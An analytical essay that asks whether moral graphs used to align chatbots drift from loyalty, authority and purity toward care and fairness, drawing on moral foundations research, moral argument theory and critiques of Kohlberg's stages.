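# Testing whether moral graphs drift from loyalty, authority and purity toward care and fairness

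## What a moral graph records and what a drift in it would be

A moral graph records which values a group of people considers wiser than which others, and in what situations. Its nodes are *values cards*, short texts that state what a person attends to when choosing by a value. Each *edge* is an arrow from one card to another that people judged wiser in a stated context. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the method with funding from OpenAI to decide which values an AI chatbot should act on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) sets out the theory behind the method and reports a first trial.

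Moral psychologists often sort values into two groups. *Binding* values (loyalty, authority, purity) hold groups together, and *individualizing* values (care, fairness) protect individual people. American conservatives tend to give binding values more weight than liberals do. Here, "drift" means a tendency for the arrows in a moral graph to run mostly from binding cards to individualizing ones. A graph with this drift would rank the values liberals already lean on most as wiser, so it would be important to know whether conservatives had judged the same way. Nobody appears to have published a test for drift in a moral graph.

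### From interview to arrow

The process starts with a question that someone might put to a chatbot. A participant tells an interviewer, itself a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, what ChatGPT ought to consider in its answer. People often open with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer then asks about choices they have made themselves, people they admire, or the good thing that the rule is there to protect, until it can list what the person pays attention to. Only items that matter in their own right stay on the list. (Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value.)

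The resulting card has a title, a one-line summary and the list. One participant first wrote that an abortion would be murder, and later accepted a card titled "Religious Adherence", though only for conversations with fellow Christians. That card's list includes feelings of loyalty and blessing that come with keeping religious principles. If a new card closely matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits, so people who share a value end up at the same node.

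A language model then groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, GPT-4 works out what both values were "really about", what the move to the second one clarifies, and how the items on the first card's list change. It then writes an *upgrade story* about a fictional person who makes that move, so the model proposes a direction before anyone votes. In one story from the trial, a person gives up "Inspiring Discipline" for "Igniting Curiosity" after realising that discipline was a means to achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive both more powerfully.

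Participants then act as *raters*. They read the story beside the two cards and judge whether the person in it became wiser, not which value they like more. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, that person no longer needs to choose by B there. A might have clarified what was important about B all along, or balanced B adequately against other things that matter. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which laid out the design before the trial, called this relation "more comprehensive".

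The definition excludes changes of interest. Participants in the trial saw no upgrade in either direction between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, since a parent who moves from one to the other has decided that something else matters but has learned nothing about the first. It is less certain that raters apply this definition. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the wording of the stories makes the intended reading more likely but cannot guarantee it, and a rater could easily fall back on the everyday sense of "wiser", which is close to "better".

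### The trial and the edge rule

For the 2023 trial, the researchers recruited 500 Americans to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three scenarios: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. Everyone judged three stories chosen for their closeness to their own value, so the graph rests on at most 1,500 judgements. It has 85 distinct values and 100 edges.

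Klingefjord and colleagues describe an edge as a pair on which a majority of participants agreed about the direction. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier post by the Meaning Alignment Institute on the same trial, gives a stricter rule. The institute discards a pair if a substantial minority of raters thinks the arrow should point the other way, or if the responses are spread too evenly over the possible answers (high entropy). The post mentions three checks but describes only these two, and it leaves the exact thresholds to the published code. Of 71 pairs with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped 2 because raters disagreed about the direction.

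The paper and the post do not match exactly. If only 71 pairs had enough votes and 2 of those were omitted as conflicts, at most 69 could have become edges, well short of the 100 reported in the paper. Those 2 pairs are just under 3% of the 71, while the paper reports omitting about 4%. The response options also differ. Raters could answer yes, no or not sure according to the paper, while the post lists an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure.

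The difference in options matters more for a test of drift than the difference in counts. With a plain "no", a rater who thinks the story runs backwards gives the same answer as one who thinks the two values are unrelated, though only the first has a view about direction. Anyone running the test would have to check the institute's data export to see which ballot and which set of edges it contains.

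The rule for selecting edges does not use raters' party. The Meaning Alignment Institute selected edges for low disagreement among all raters together, so a published edge does not show how Republicans and Democrats each voted on it. The institute did search the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values and both judged the same third value wiser, and it found many.

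### What the arrows decide

An arrow's direction matters because the arrows, rather than the popularity of the cards, pick the winning values. Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A card scores well if arrows reach it from cards that themselves score well:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

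The sum runs over every card u with an arrow into v. N is the number of cards, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A card with no outgoing arrows shares its score evenly among all the cards.

In an invented graph of three cards, one arrow runs from Obedience to Guidance and another from Guidance to Empathy. Empathy wins with a score of 0.47, ahead of Guidance at 0.34 and Obedience at 0.18. If the arrow between Guidance and Empathy is reversed, Guidance wins with 0.57, and Empathy drops to 0.21, level with Obedience. Reversing that one arrow changes the winner without requiring anyone's own values to change.

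In the trial, something similar happened to "Informed Autonomy", the value articulated most often by participants who had had or considered an abortion. As Klingefjord and colleagues added edges from more participants, it rose to first place by PageRank, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. They consider this a strength of the method, because it lets the values of people with relevant experience rise without anyone naming experts in advance. But the same mechanism would amplify a drift, because a card at the end of a long chain of arrows is credited with endorsements from people who never compared it with their own value.

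The winning values are meant to shape a chatbot's behaviour. In one proposed training scheme, human annotators or a language model would look up the highest-ranking value for the context and score the chatbot's possible replies by how well they follow it. For instance, "Religious Adherence" is in a branch of the graph whose winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs the chatbot toward a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith.

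### The five foundations and their link to ideology

Moral foundations theory holds that people share a few innate psychological systems that make some moral ideas easy to learn, and that upbringing and culture build different moralities on them. The five usual foundations are care for the vulnerable, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, called care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they support moralities centred on the rights and welfare of individuals. They called the other three binding because they support moralities of group loyalty, duty and self-control. They also warned that the division need not match left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have put the group first and libertarians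 on the right prize individual liberty.

In four studies, Graham and colleagues found that liberals endorsed care and fairness much more strongly than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed all five foundations more evenly. In the first study, 1,613 adults who had volunteered at a research website rated how relevant 15 concerns were to their own judgements of right and wrong. Liberals outnumbered conservatives 902 to 264. The researchers describe such ratings as people's theories about their own morality, which may differ from how those people judge an actual case.

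How big is the gap? *Seeing beyond political affiliations*, an experiment on how people respond to Facebook profiles of Democrats and Republicans, includes a typical set of scores:

| | Individualizing score | Binding score |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 29.19 | 20.52 |
| Republicans | 26.56 | 25.34 |

The parties differ by about 0.6 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals vary) on individualizing values and about 0.9 on binding ones. Party accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in binding scores and half as much in individualizing scores, so the two parties overlap heavily. Both rated individualizing values above binding ones, though Republicans did so only slightly. *Moral Foundations Predict Perceptions of Moral Permissibility* also found that ideology was more strongly associated with binding values among American students, with conservatism having a coefficient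 of 0.30 for binding values and −0.16 for individualizing ones.

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples. They included 192,870 people who took the questionnaire at YourMorals.org, a site associated with the theory's proponents, and 33,804 independent participants. The basic difference between liberals and conservatives remained, but the effects in the YourMorals data looked inflated, perhaps because people with a strong interest in politics seek out such a site. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas added that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics did not differ, and that almost every political group ranked not harming others first. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) found effects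 of similar size in 175 samples from other countries, though they were weaker in more traditional and group-oriented cultures.

All of this comes from questionnaires, and the gap between liberals and conservatives shrinks when people judge concrete acts. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) showed British and American respondents pairs of short scenes from a set of 74, each with someone violating one of the foundations, and asked which act was worse. The severity rankings of the American left and right correlated at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a separate American sample compared abstract items from the standard questionnaire in the same way, the correlation was 0.37. Between strong liberals and strong conservatives, the correlation was 0.82 for the scenes and 0.05 for the abstract items.

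Rating an upgrade story falls between these two tasks. The rater compares a pair and reads about a particular person, as in the scenes, but compares general values, as in the questionnaire. The scenes were also mostly apolitical, whereas two of the trial's three scenarios concerned abortion and January 6. The party gap among raters could plausibly fall anywhere in the range, and the existing surveys aren't enough to determine where. Blumenau and Lauderdale also found that respondents of every ideology rated purity violations about as severe as those of care and fairness, and much more severe than those of loyalty and authority, so people may not treat the binding values as a block when they make comparisons.

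The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, ideology explained 14% of the variation in binding values toward one's own group and 10% in individualizing values toward outsiders, but almost none in binding values toward outsiders or individualizing values toward one's own group. Newer work has measured relative priorities by subtracting each person's average score from their score on each foundation. According to PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives*, the ideological contrast is then clearer than in raw scores. This is relevant to moral graphs, where every judgement is relative.

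Some researchers doubt that liberals and conservatives have different moral foundations. A study covered in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* traces their disagreement to whom they see as vulnerable to harm. Liberals see a much wider gap in vulnerability between marginalised groups and the powerful than conservatives do. If that is right, two raters could both endorse a card about care while picturing different people in need of it.

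### Measuring a drift

To look for a drift, a researcher first gives each card a *foundation code*, a label or score for the foundations it expresses. The researcher then uses only the edges that join a binding card to an individualizing one. The *drift count*, D, is the number of these edges that run from binding to individualizing minus the number that run the other way.

Many edges may drop out for that reason. The move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" looks like a step away from authority, but not obviously one toward care or fairness. "Faith-anchored personal growth" is just as hard to classify because it mixes religion and individual conscience.

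Suppose that 30 edges join the two groups, with 21 pointing toward the individualizing card and 9 toward the binding card. Then D is 12. Chance alone could produce some imbalance, so the researcher needs a *null hypothesis*, which is that there is no drift, and a *null model*, which describes what the graph would look like without drift. The simplest null model treats the direction of each of the 30 edges as the toss of a fair coin.

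The *p-value* is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Thirty fair coin tosses split 21 to 9 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the p-value here is about 0.04. This means that a graph without drift would rarely produce such a split, not that there is a 4% chance of no drift. The p-value is only as reliable as the null model, which treats edges as independent coin tosses even though real edges share cards and raters.

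A p-value also doesn't measure how strong the drift is. Statisticians often measure that with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds that an edge in the invented graph runs toward the individualizing card are 21 to 9, or 2.33, so the log-odds are 0.85. An even split would give zero, and the same imbalance in the opposite direction would give −0.85.

Log-odds make it easy to compare groups of raters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that liberal raters favour the individualizing card in 75% of their judgements on such pairs and conservative raters in 60%. The log-odds are 1.10 for liberals and 0.41 for conservatives. Both are above zero, so if neither result is due to chance, the drift appears in both groups, which is *cross-party agreement*, though it is stronger among liberals. If conservatives had favoured the individualizing card only 40% of the time, their log-odds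 would be −0.41 and the drift would have a *partisan direction*. The pooled votes could still lean toward the individualizing card if there were at least as many liberal raters as conservative ones.

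## The case that a drift reflects moral learning shared across parties

A one-way drift in a moral graph isn't evidence of bias by itself. If people compared old and new charts of the same coast and drew an arrow to the more accurate one each time, nearly all the arrows would point to newer charts, and the pattern wouldn't need correcting. A moral graph may drift because people who once chose by loyalty or authority have learned something, and conservatives may be able to see that as well as liberals can.

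Anyone who defends this view needs to explain how one value can improve on another and why the improvement should run toward care and fairness. The first explanation comes from philosophy, and the second comes from research on public opinion.

### How one value can improve on another

Klingefjord and colleagues draw on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. As they read Taylor, a person makes an "epistemic gain" by moving to a value that corrects an error or omission in the old one. They take from Chang the idea of a more comprehensive value, which shows how to balance concerns that used to compete, such as when honesty should come before tact.

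In both cases the justification is local. People only have to compare the two values and see that the move between them fixed something, without deriving the new value from a supreme principle such as Kant's categorical imperative or the maximisation of pleasure. This is also why Klingefjord and colleagues don't want to average people's values or pick the ones with the broadest support. People revise their values as they notice things they had overlooked, and an average would lose that learning.

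Suppose a nurse covers for colleagues' mistakes out of loyalty to the team. After one mistake harms a patient, she realises that loyalty mattered because people on a ward need to be able to rely on each other, and that patients rely on them too. She now acts out of care for everyone who depends on the team. If she can also use that value to decide when to stand by a colleague, she no longer needs the old one, and she has become wiser in the moral graph's sense.

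But it is just as easy to invent a nurse who starts with impartial concern for every patient, burns out, and learns that good care depends on loyalty to a particular team. The account that Klingefjord and colleagues take from Taylor and Chang explains why learning would leave a direction in the graph, but it gives no reason to expect one direction over the other.

### Why opinion might move toward care and fairness

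Moral argument theory, which Swedish researchers developed to explain trends in public opinion, offers a reason. Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, set out to explain why liberal opinions had spread in the United States even though the share of people calling themselves liberal had not grown. Between 1972 and 2012, the share of Americans who found homosexual relations morally acceptable rose from 11% to 42%, and acceptance of sex before marriage rose from 27% to 56%. Yet the share who called themselves liberal slipped from 31% in 1974 to 28% in 2012.

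Their explanation starts with two imaginary people, one who cares only about harm and one who cares about both harm and purity. An argument that banning same-sex marriage hurts people can persuade either of them, but an argument that same-sex marriage is impure can persuade only the second, so only the second can move in both directions. If liberals tend to resemble the first person and conservatives the second, overall opinion should gradually move toward the side with the better harm argument.

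In later versions of the theory, the arguments that appeal to everyone concern harm, fairness and liberty. The opinion that these arguments support better has the *argument advantage*. The theory assumes that people sometimes hear each other's arguments and occasionally change their minds, and that only certain arguments can credibly support a given opinion. Occasional changes of mind are enough for the theory even if most moral views don't come from argument, provided other influences don't push harder in the opposite direction.

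Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the mechanism in two equations. Let L and C be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, q the proportion of liberals in the population, and X the share of the whole population that holds the opinion. Then, in each round of discussion:

change in L = k × [(1 − L) × X − (1 − a) × L × (1 − X)]

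change in C = k × q × (L − C)

Here a is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1, and k combines the chance of hearing an argument with the chance that it works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each split evenly on an issue. In each round, everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person. Conservatives who hear the opposing side switch 20% of the time. Liberals who hear it switch to the advantaged opinion 20% of the time but abandon that opinion only 10% of the time. In the first round, 250 of the liberals who reject the advantaged opinion hear an argument for it, and 50 switch. Another 250 who already hold it hear an argument against it, and 25 switch. The advantaged opinion therefore gains 25 liberal supporters. Among conservatives, 50 people switch each way, so there is no net change.

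In the second round, though, slightly more than half of the arguments in circulation favour the advantaged opinion, because 25 more liberals now hold it. Conservatives are as open to one side as before, but they hear it more often, and so they begin to move too. Carrying the same numbers forward gives:

| Round | Liberals holding the opinion | Conservatives holding the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
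| 10 | 69% | 57% |
| 20 | 80% | 69% |
| 30 | 88% | 79% |

The gap between the groups opens to about 12 points and then starts to close. A poll of only the first ten rounds would show growing polarisation, even though both groups were moving in the same direction. The sociologists Baldassarri and Park describe this pattern in American opinion on moral issues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization* (2019). Democrats adopt progressive views early and Republicans adopt them more slowly, so the gap widens before it narrows. In *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (2024), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested the theory's predictions about such trends on 55 issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, and generally confirmed them.

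### The evidence from opinion polls

The main American test came in 2019, when Strimling and three co-authors compared the theory with 44 years of polling. They covered 74 issues, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions more strongly linked to arguments about harm and fairness gained support, and those with the strongest links gained it fastest. Opinions based on loyalty, authority, purity or religion sometimes gained support for a while but lost it in the long run across the political spectrum.

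To measure argument advantage, the researchers show people a moral question and a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the arguments that could support their own answer, then the ones they'd expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. The score is the average difference between the two sides on the widely accepted kinds of argument. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* found that people on the left and right in Britain and the United States match arguments to answers in nearly the same way, so the score doesn't just reflect the raters' own opinions.

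The theory also helps with forecasting. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tested how well argument advantage, combined with polls up to 2010, could predict American opinion on 63 issues in 2018. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 5.3 when extending each issue's past trend and 6.7 when assuming no change. Starting from 2016, argument advantage did no better than past trends, though opinion changed little over those two years. These forecasts were retrospective, but the researchers also published predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030.

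Those predictions may be facing a hard test. The Survey Center on American Life (2025) described Americans as "changing course" on several cultural issues, including gay rights and gender roles. The theory allows for events that temporarily shift opinion, so a short reversal would fit it, but a long one would not, because the arguments are supposed to exert a constant force.

In the 2025 global study, Strimling and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside the English-speaking world. They used 33 moral questions that international surveys had repeated over the years, with data from 94 societies, and recruited 965 people in Greece and the United States to score the arguments. They preregistered the main test, committing to the analysis in advance. The correlation between argument advantage and the speed and direction of change was 0.87 across 10 issues in 50 societies. In data from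 a separate survey programme, covering 15 issues in 14 societies, it was only 0.54, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. Across all the data, it was 0.63.

The largest shift was on homosexuality. The odds that a person would call it justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, enough to raise acceptance from 30% to 45%. But some of the 33 issues overlap, so they provide fewer than 33 independent pieces of evidence. Homosexuality, abortion, premarital sex and adultery each appear in both sources of survey data, and two more items concern protest marches and protest meetings.

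The theory clearly failed on one issue. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for doing so fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration changed people's view of the practical consequences, which the theory leaves out. They also acknowledge a rival explanation for the general trend, that people turn toward individual rights and self-expression as their societies become richer and more secure. Both sides of politics could move together for that reason without persuading each other.

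For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most inconsiderate behaviour, as we would expect if concern for others were growing. They had also become stricter about the most vulgar behaviour, which is harder to explain if concerns about purity are weakening.

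One limit on applying this research to a moral graph is that it counts liberty as an individualizing value, while the graph's drift count covers only care and fairness. Much of the movement on divorce, sex and drugs could be toward liberty. People might then judge a card such as "Informed Autonomy" wiser than a card about religious duty, as the theory predicts, but that edge would not add to the drift count.

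The other, more basic limit is that the polls track opinions on issues, not changes in values. Eriksson and Strimling present their theory as an explanation of how opinions can become more liberal without a matching change in values. In the theory, a conservative who comes to accept same-sex marriage still cares about purity as much as before, but has heard a good argument about fairness. A moral graph, however, is supposed to record people learning to choose by a different value. To apply the poll findings to moral graphs, we have to assume that raters respond to an upgrade story much as they would to an argument on an issue. That seems reasonable, since the story gives reasons for moving to the new value, but none of these studies tested it.

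### Which arguments persuade whom

Polls can't show that arguments caused the change, so the best direct evidence comes from an experiment. For *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) recruited 375 Americans, recorded their values and politics, and asked for their positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. The participants then read short arguments that appealed either to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and tradition. Liberals and conservatives both shifted their positions in response to the care and fairness arguments, but only conservatives did so in response to the others.

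According to the institute's summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, participants' own values were a better predictor of which arguments worked on them than their political affiliation was. A Republican who puts little weight on authority should respond like a liberal, so splitting raters by party will understate the difference between the two kinds of people the theory describes.

The experiment doesn't show that conservatives find care and fairness *more* persuasive than loyalty, and in at least one case they found fairness less persuasive. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes an experiment with 397 participants from the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives who read a loyalty-based message against Donald Trump supported him less afterwards than conservatives who read a fairness-based one. Strimling and colleagues describe the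 earlier experiments on moral persuasion as mixed. If loyalty arguments often work better on conservatives, then conservatives would drift away from care and fairness whenever they talked among themselves, and only the influence of liberals could pull them back.

Data on everyday political discussion raise a similar difficulty. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, used two large American surveys, the General Social Survey (4,395 people) and the American National Election Studies (17,653). They tested whether people who discuss politics more often are more likely to hold the advantaged opinion on issues with a clear argument advantage. Among liberals, an increase of one standard deviation in discussion frequency raised the odds of holding that opinion by about 13% in both surveys. Among conservatives, the same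 increase had almost no effect in the General Social Survey and lowered the odds by about 6% in the election surveys.

This is a problem for the idea of shared learning, because if conservatives learn from good arguments about harm and fairness, those who hear the most arguments should have learned the most. Eriksson and colleagues answer that people who talk about politics a lot tend to talk with their own side. Conservatives who argue with other conservatives, they argue, hear persuasive points in both directions, and the effects cancel out. In their view, liberals who often discuss politics have moved further in the same direction as everyone else.

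That answer is consistent with the model, but it makes the conservatives' shift weaker evidence of moral learning. In the second equation above, conservatives move only when L is larger than C, so they change because liberals have changed first and the mix of arguments around them has shifted. The surveys can't show whether this is right, because they measured discussion at a single point in time, and people who talk politics often may differ in other ways that affect their opinions.

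### Does wide acceptance make the change an improvement?

When people who disagree about much else change their views in the same direction for reasons they share, it is at least more plausible that they have noticed something real than when one group moves alone. An appeal to harm gives everyone a reason they already recognise, whereas a liberal who appeals to purity would persuade only some of a mixed audience. Eriksson and Strimling also expect the process to work mainly in societies with free speech and a variety of media, and Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments have an effect only if people are discussing the question. One would hope to find learning where discussion is open, and a change that depended on censorship would be much more suspicious.

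But the mechanism would work just as well if the change were a mistake. Eriksson and Strimling proved that, in their model, the opinion favoured by the more biased group tends to become the majority opinion. A group is biased if its members are much easier to persuade in one direction than in the other. The result holds whichever group that is. Suppose some people responded only to arguments about purity, while everyone else responded to arguments about both purity and harm. Opinion in both groups would then drift toward purity, with the purity-only group ahead. Purity arguments would be the ones everybody accepted, but nobody who now cites wide acceptance in favour of care and fairness would regard that drift as progress.

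Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*, attribute the real trend in public opinion to liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments, which leaves conservatives constantly catching up. Whether that refusal is wise depends on whether loyalty, authority and purity deserve weight, which the spread of an opinion can't show.

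A new value meets Taylor's and Chang's standard only if it preserves what was important in the old one or balances it properly against other things, so popularity isn't enough. Someone who never saw the point of authority is badly placed to judge whether a move from authority to care meets that standard, and may see a gain simply because nothing they cared about was lost. Conservatives who care about both values are better placed. If they judge that the person in the story has become wiser, their votes are stronger evidence of learning than liberals' votes. A moral graph could therefore supply evidence that opinion polls can't, because its raters answer a question about wisdom and researchers can look separately at the raters who also value authority.

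### What this view predicts

If a drift reflects learning that both parties can recognise, it should be positive among both liberal and conservative raters. It will probably be stronger among liberals, who on this theory readily accept a story that ends in care or fairness and resist one that ends in loyalty or authority.

The prediction for conservatives is less certain. The model's simplified conservatives respond equally to both kinds of argument, so if they judged stories the same way, they would favour the individualizing card about half the time and show no drift. Real conservatives seem to lean slightly toward care and fairness. People relied more on individualizing than on binding values, on average, in every society for which Strimling and colleagues had questionnaire data, and *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* adds that almost nobody ranks the binding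 kinds of argument higher. This suggests a small positive drift among conservatives, which a small sample could easily miss.

The size of the drift should also vary by topic. The Swedish researchers say American opinion on abortion has moved slowly because considerations of harm and fairness are much less clear-cut there than on gay rights. If they are right, the abortion scenario in the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial should show a weaker drift than a scenario in which those considerations all favour one side. A drift only among liberals would still be compatible with moral argument theory, but it would count against the claim that the two parties had recognised the same improvement.

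## The case that a drift is a liberal direction described as wisdom

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral outlooks in his stages of moral development and placed liberal ones near the top. Since the early 1980s, critics have argued that he mistook liberal politics for moral maturity. If the people who rate upgrade stories make the same mistake, an arrow from loyalty to fairness in a moral graph would be evidence of their politics rather than of moral learning.

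### Kohlberg's stages and the anthropologists' objection

Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages on three levels. At the lowest level, people judge an act by the rewards and punishments it brings. At the conventional level, they judge by the norms of their group, and at Stage 4 they defend law and established authority. At the postconventional level (Stages 5 and 6), they use principles of justice and fairness to judge the laws. Kohlberg held that people move through the stages in this order and don't go back.

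The upper half of the scheme would be an arrow from respect for authority to fairness if drawn as a moral graph. It doesn't perfectly match a drift toward care and fairness, because the scheme gives care no special rank. The psychologist Carol Gilligan complained that the approach favoured reasoning about justice over reasoning about care.

Anthropologists had a different complaint. As Carolyn Pope Edwards describes the dispute, both sides agree that ethical talk has a structure, but Kohlberg thought each person builds it while growing up, whereas anthropologists typically think a culture makes it and adults pass it on to children. One of them, Richard Shweder, distinguished an ethics of autonomy from an ethics of community and an ethics of divinity, a scheme to which Haidt says moral foundations theory owes a great deal. On this view, a person could reason very subtly about duty or sanctity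 and still get a low score from Kohlberg, who reserved the top stages for the ethics of autonomy.

Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, raised this objection against their own field. Psychologists had agreed that morality was about harm, rights and justice. By that definition, conservatives who oppose social justice programmes look immoral, so researchers attributed their opposition to non-moral motives, such as a wish to justify the existing system. Haidt and Graham replied that most moralities are much broader and value institutions as much as individuals, or more.

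Philosophers who write about moral progress are open to the same charge. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) surveys their work and lists the kinds of change they count as progress. One is the widening of the moral circle, which loosens loyalty because people stop treating group membership as a reason to favour anyone. Another is "proper demoralization", which loosens purity because people stop condemning things such as homosexuality and sex outside marriage. Many theorists begin with examples that they assume most people accept, and critics object that this takes the status quo for granted. Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that the Enlightenment had left Western morality incoherent, would presumably draw many of the arrows the other way.

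This doesn't make the stages wrong. A culture can be the first to notice something true, and liberals liking a conclusion isn't evidence against it. The critics needed evidence that a high score reflects political allegiance rather than skill.

### Taking a moral test as somebody else

The evidence came from the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest based on Kohlberg's stages. People read six dilemmas, including one about a man named Heinz whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. For each dilemma, they rate a list of considerations by importance and rank the top four. The *P score* is the percentage of these choices, weighted by rank, that belong to Stages 5 and 6.

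Supporters of the test believed that nobody could fake a high score, because people can't pick out reasoning more advanced than their own. *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes a 1975 experiment that seemed to confirm this. People who tried to look bad got lower scores, but people who tried to look good didn't get higher ones.

In 1983, Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone gave a moral reasoning test to left-wing, moderate and right-wing students, who answered once as themselves and once as someone with a different political position. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical than when they answered as themselves. On Kohlberg's account this shouldn't happen, because a student at Stage 4 lacks the concepts that a higher score requires and can't acquire them by pretending. Emler and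 his co-authors inferred that these students understood principled arguments but chose others. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) quotes them as writing that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

Other researchers have mostly found the same. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, repeated the exercise with 75 politically active students and graduates in another political culture and agreed with Emler. The accounting researchers Fisher and Sweeney repeated it twice, with 112 and 137 American students. Scores rose when the students answered as an extreme liberal would and fell when they answered as an extreme conservative would.

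Bernardi and colleagues found no such effect in 115 students. Their liberals scored slightly lower than their conservatives, and pretending did not significantly change any group's scores. They blamed the disagreement on Fisher and Sweeney's way of sorting students, which counted only the exact midpoint of a seven-point scale as moderate. That explanation is unlikely, because they still found no effect when they sorted their own students in a similar way. Their students were younger, with an average P score of 27 against 38 in Fisher and Sweeney's samples, and may have known less about how committed liberals and conservatives argue. Only about 22 of them were liberals, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

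A third experiment by Fisher and Sweeney comes closest to what raters do with a moral graph. They split 221 students into two groups. One group took the test in the usual way, and liberals scored higher than moderates and conservatives. The other group identified the statements "designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment". Compared with their counterparts in the first group, conservatives scored higher and liberals scored somewhat lower, and the political gap disappeared. It seems that conservatives could spot the answers that the psychologists ranked highest about as well as liberals could, but chose them less often when giving their own views.

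### How well the defence of the test succeeds

In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma and other colleagues of Rest (1999) replied to a later paper by Emler in the same vein. They accepted that researchers can shift scores by changing the instructions, but denied that this is direct evidence about what the test measures under ordinary ones. They have a point, because being able to imitate a way of reasoning doesn't show that people who normally reason that way are pretending.

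But if right-wing students can produce principled answers on request, a low score shows only that a person ranks other considerations higher, not that they fail to understand principled reasoning. We would expect people's politics to influence that ranking.

Narvaez and colleagues offer a fuller defence. They point to more than 400 published articles, including studies in which P scores rise with age and education, within the same people over time, and after moral education. They accept the political link, and a review by members of the group found 37 significant associations between the test and liberal attitudes, usually with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60. They think the link exists because people who come to judge laws by shared ideals also stop supporting authority without question, and usually find liberal positions more appealing. They also think the ideology of people's group shapes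 how their moral judgement develops.

To show that the test adds information beyond a person's politics, they surveyed 96 members of two churches in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one liberal and one conservative. Together, P score, religious ideology and political identity predicted opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech better than any one measure alone, with a correlation of 0.79. But they measured political identity with a single five-point question, which leaves out much of a person's politics, and the P score could be measuring the rest. The opinions were also political, since the questionnaire's designer had chosen the 30 contested items for how sharply they divided a civil liberties group from a more selective one.

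They also insist that people on the right can reason postconventionally, and name Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer as right-wing communitarians whose philosophies qualify. The choice is odd, since Walzer co-edited the left-wing magazine *Dissent* for decades.

The most recent defence, Han's (2023) *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, is statistical. Han gave a short version of the test to more than 1,400 students at a university in the southern United States. He checked whether Democrats, for example, were more likely to answer any item in the postconventional way than Republicans with the same overall level of moral reasoning. No item favoured a political group by a meaningful amount. However, this method only detects items that are out of line with the rest of the test, and Emler's charge was about the whole test. If every item leaned toward liberals by the same amount, their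 overall scores would rise and no single item would stand out.

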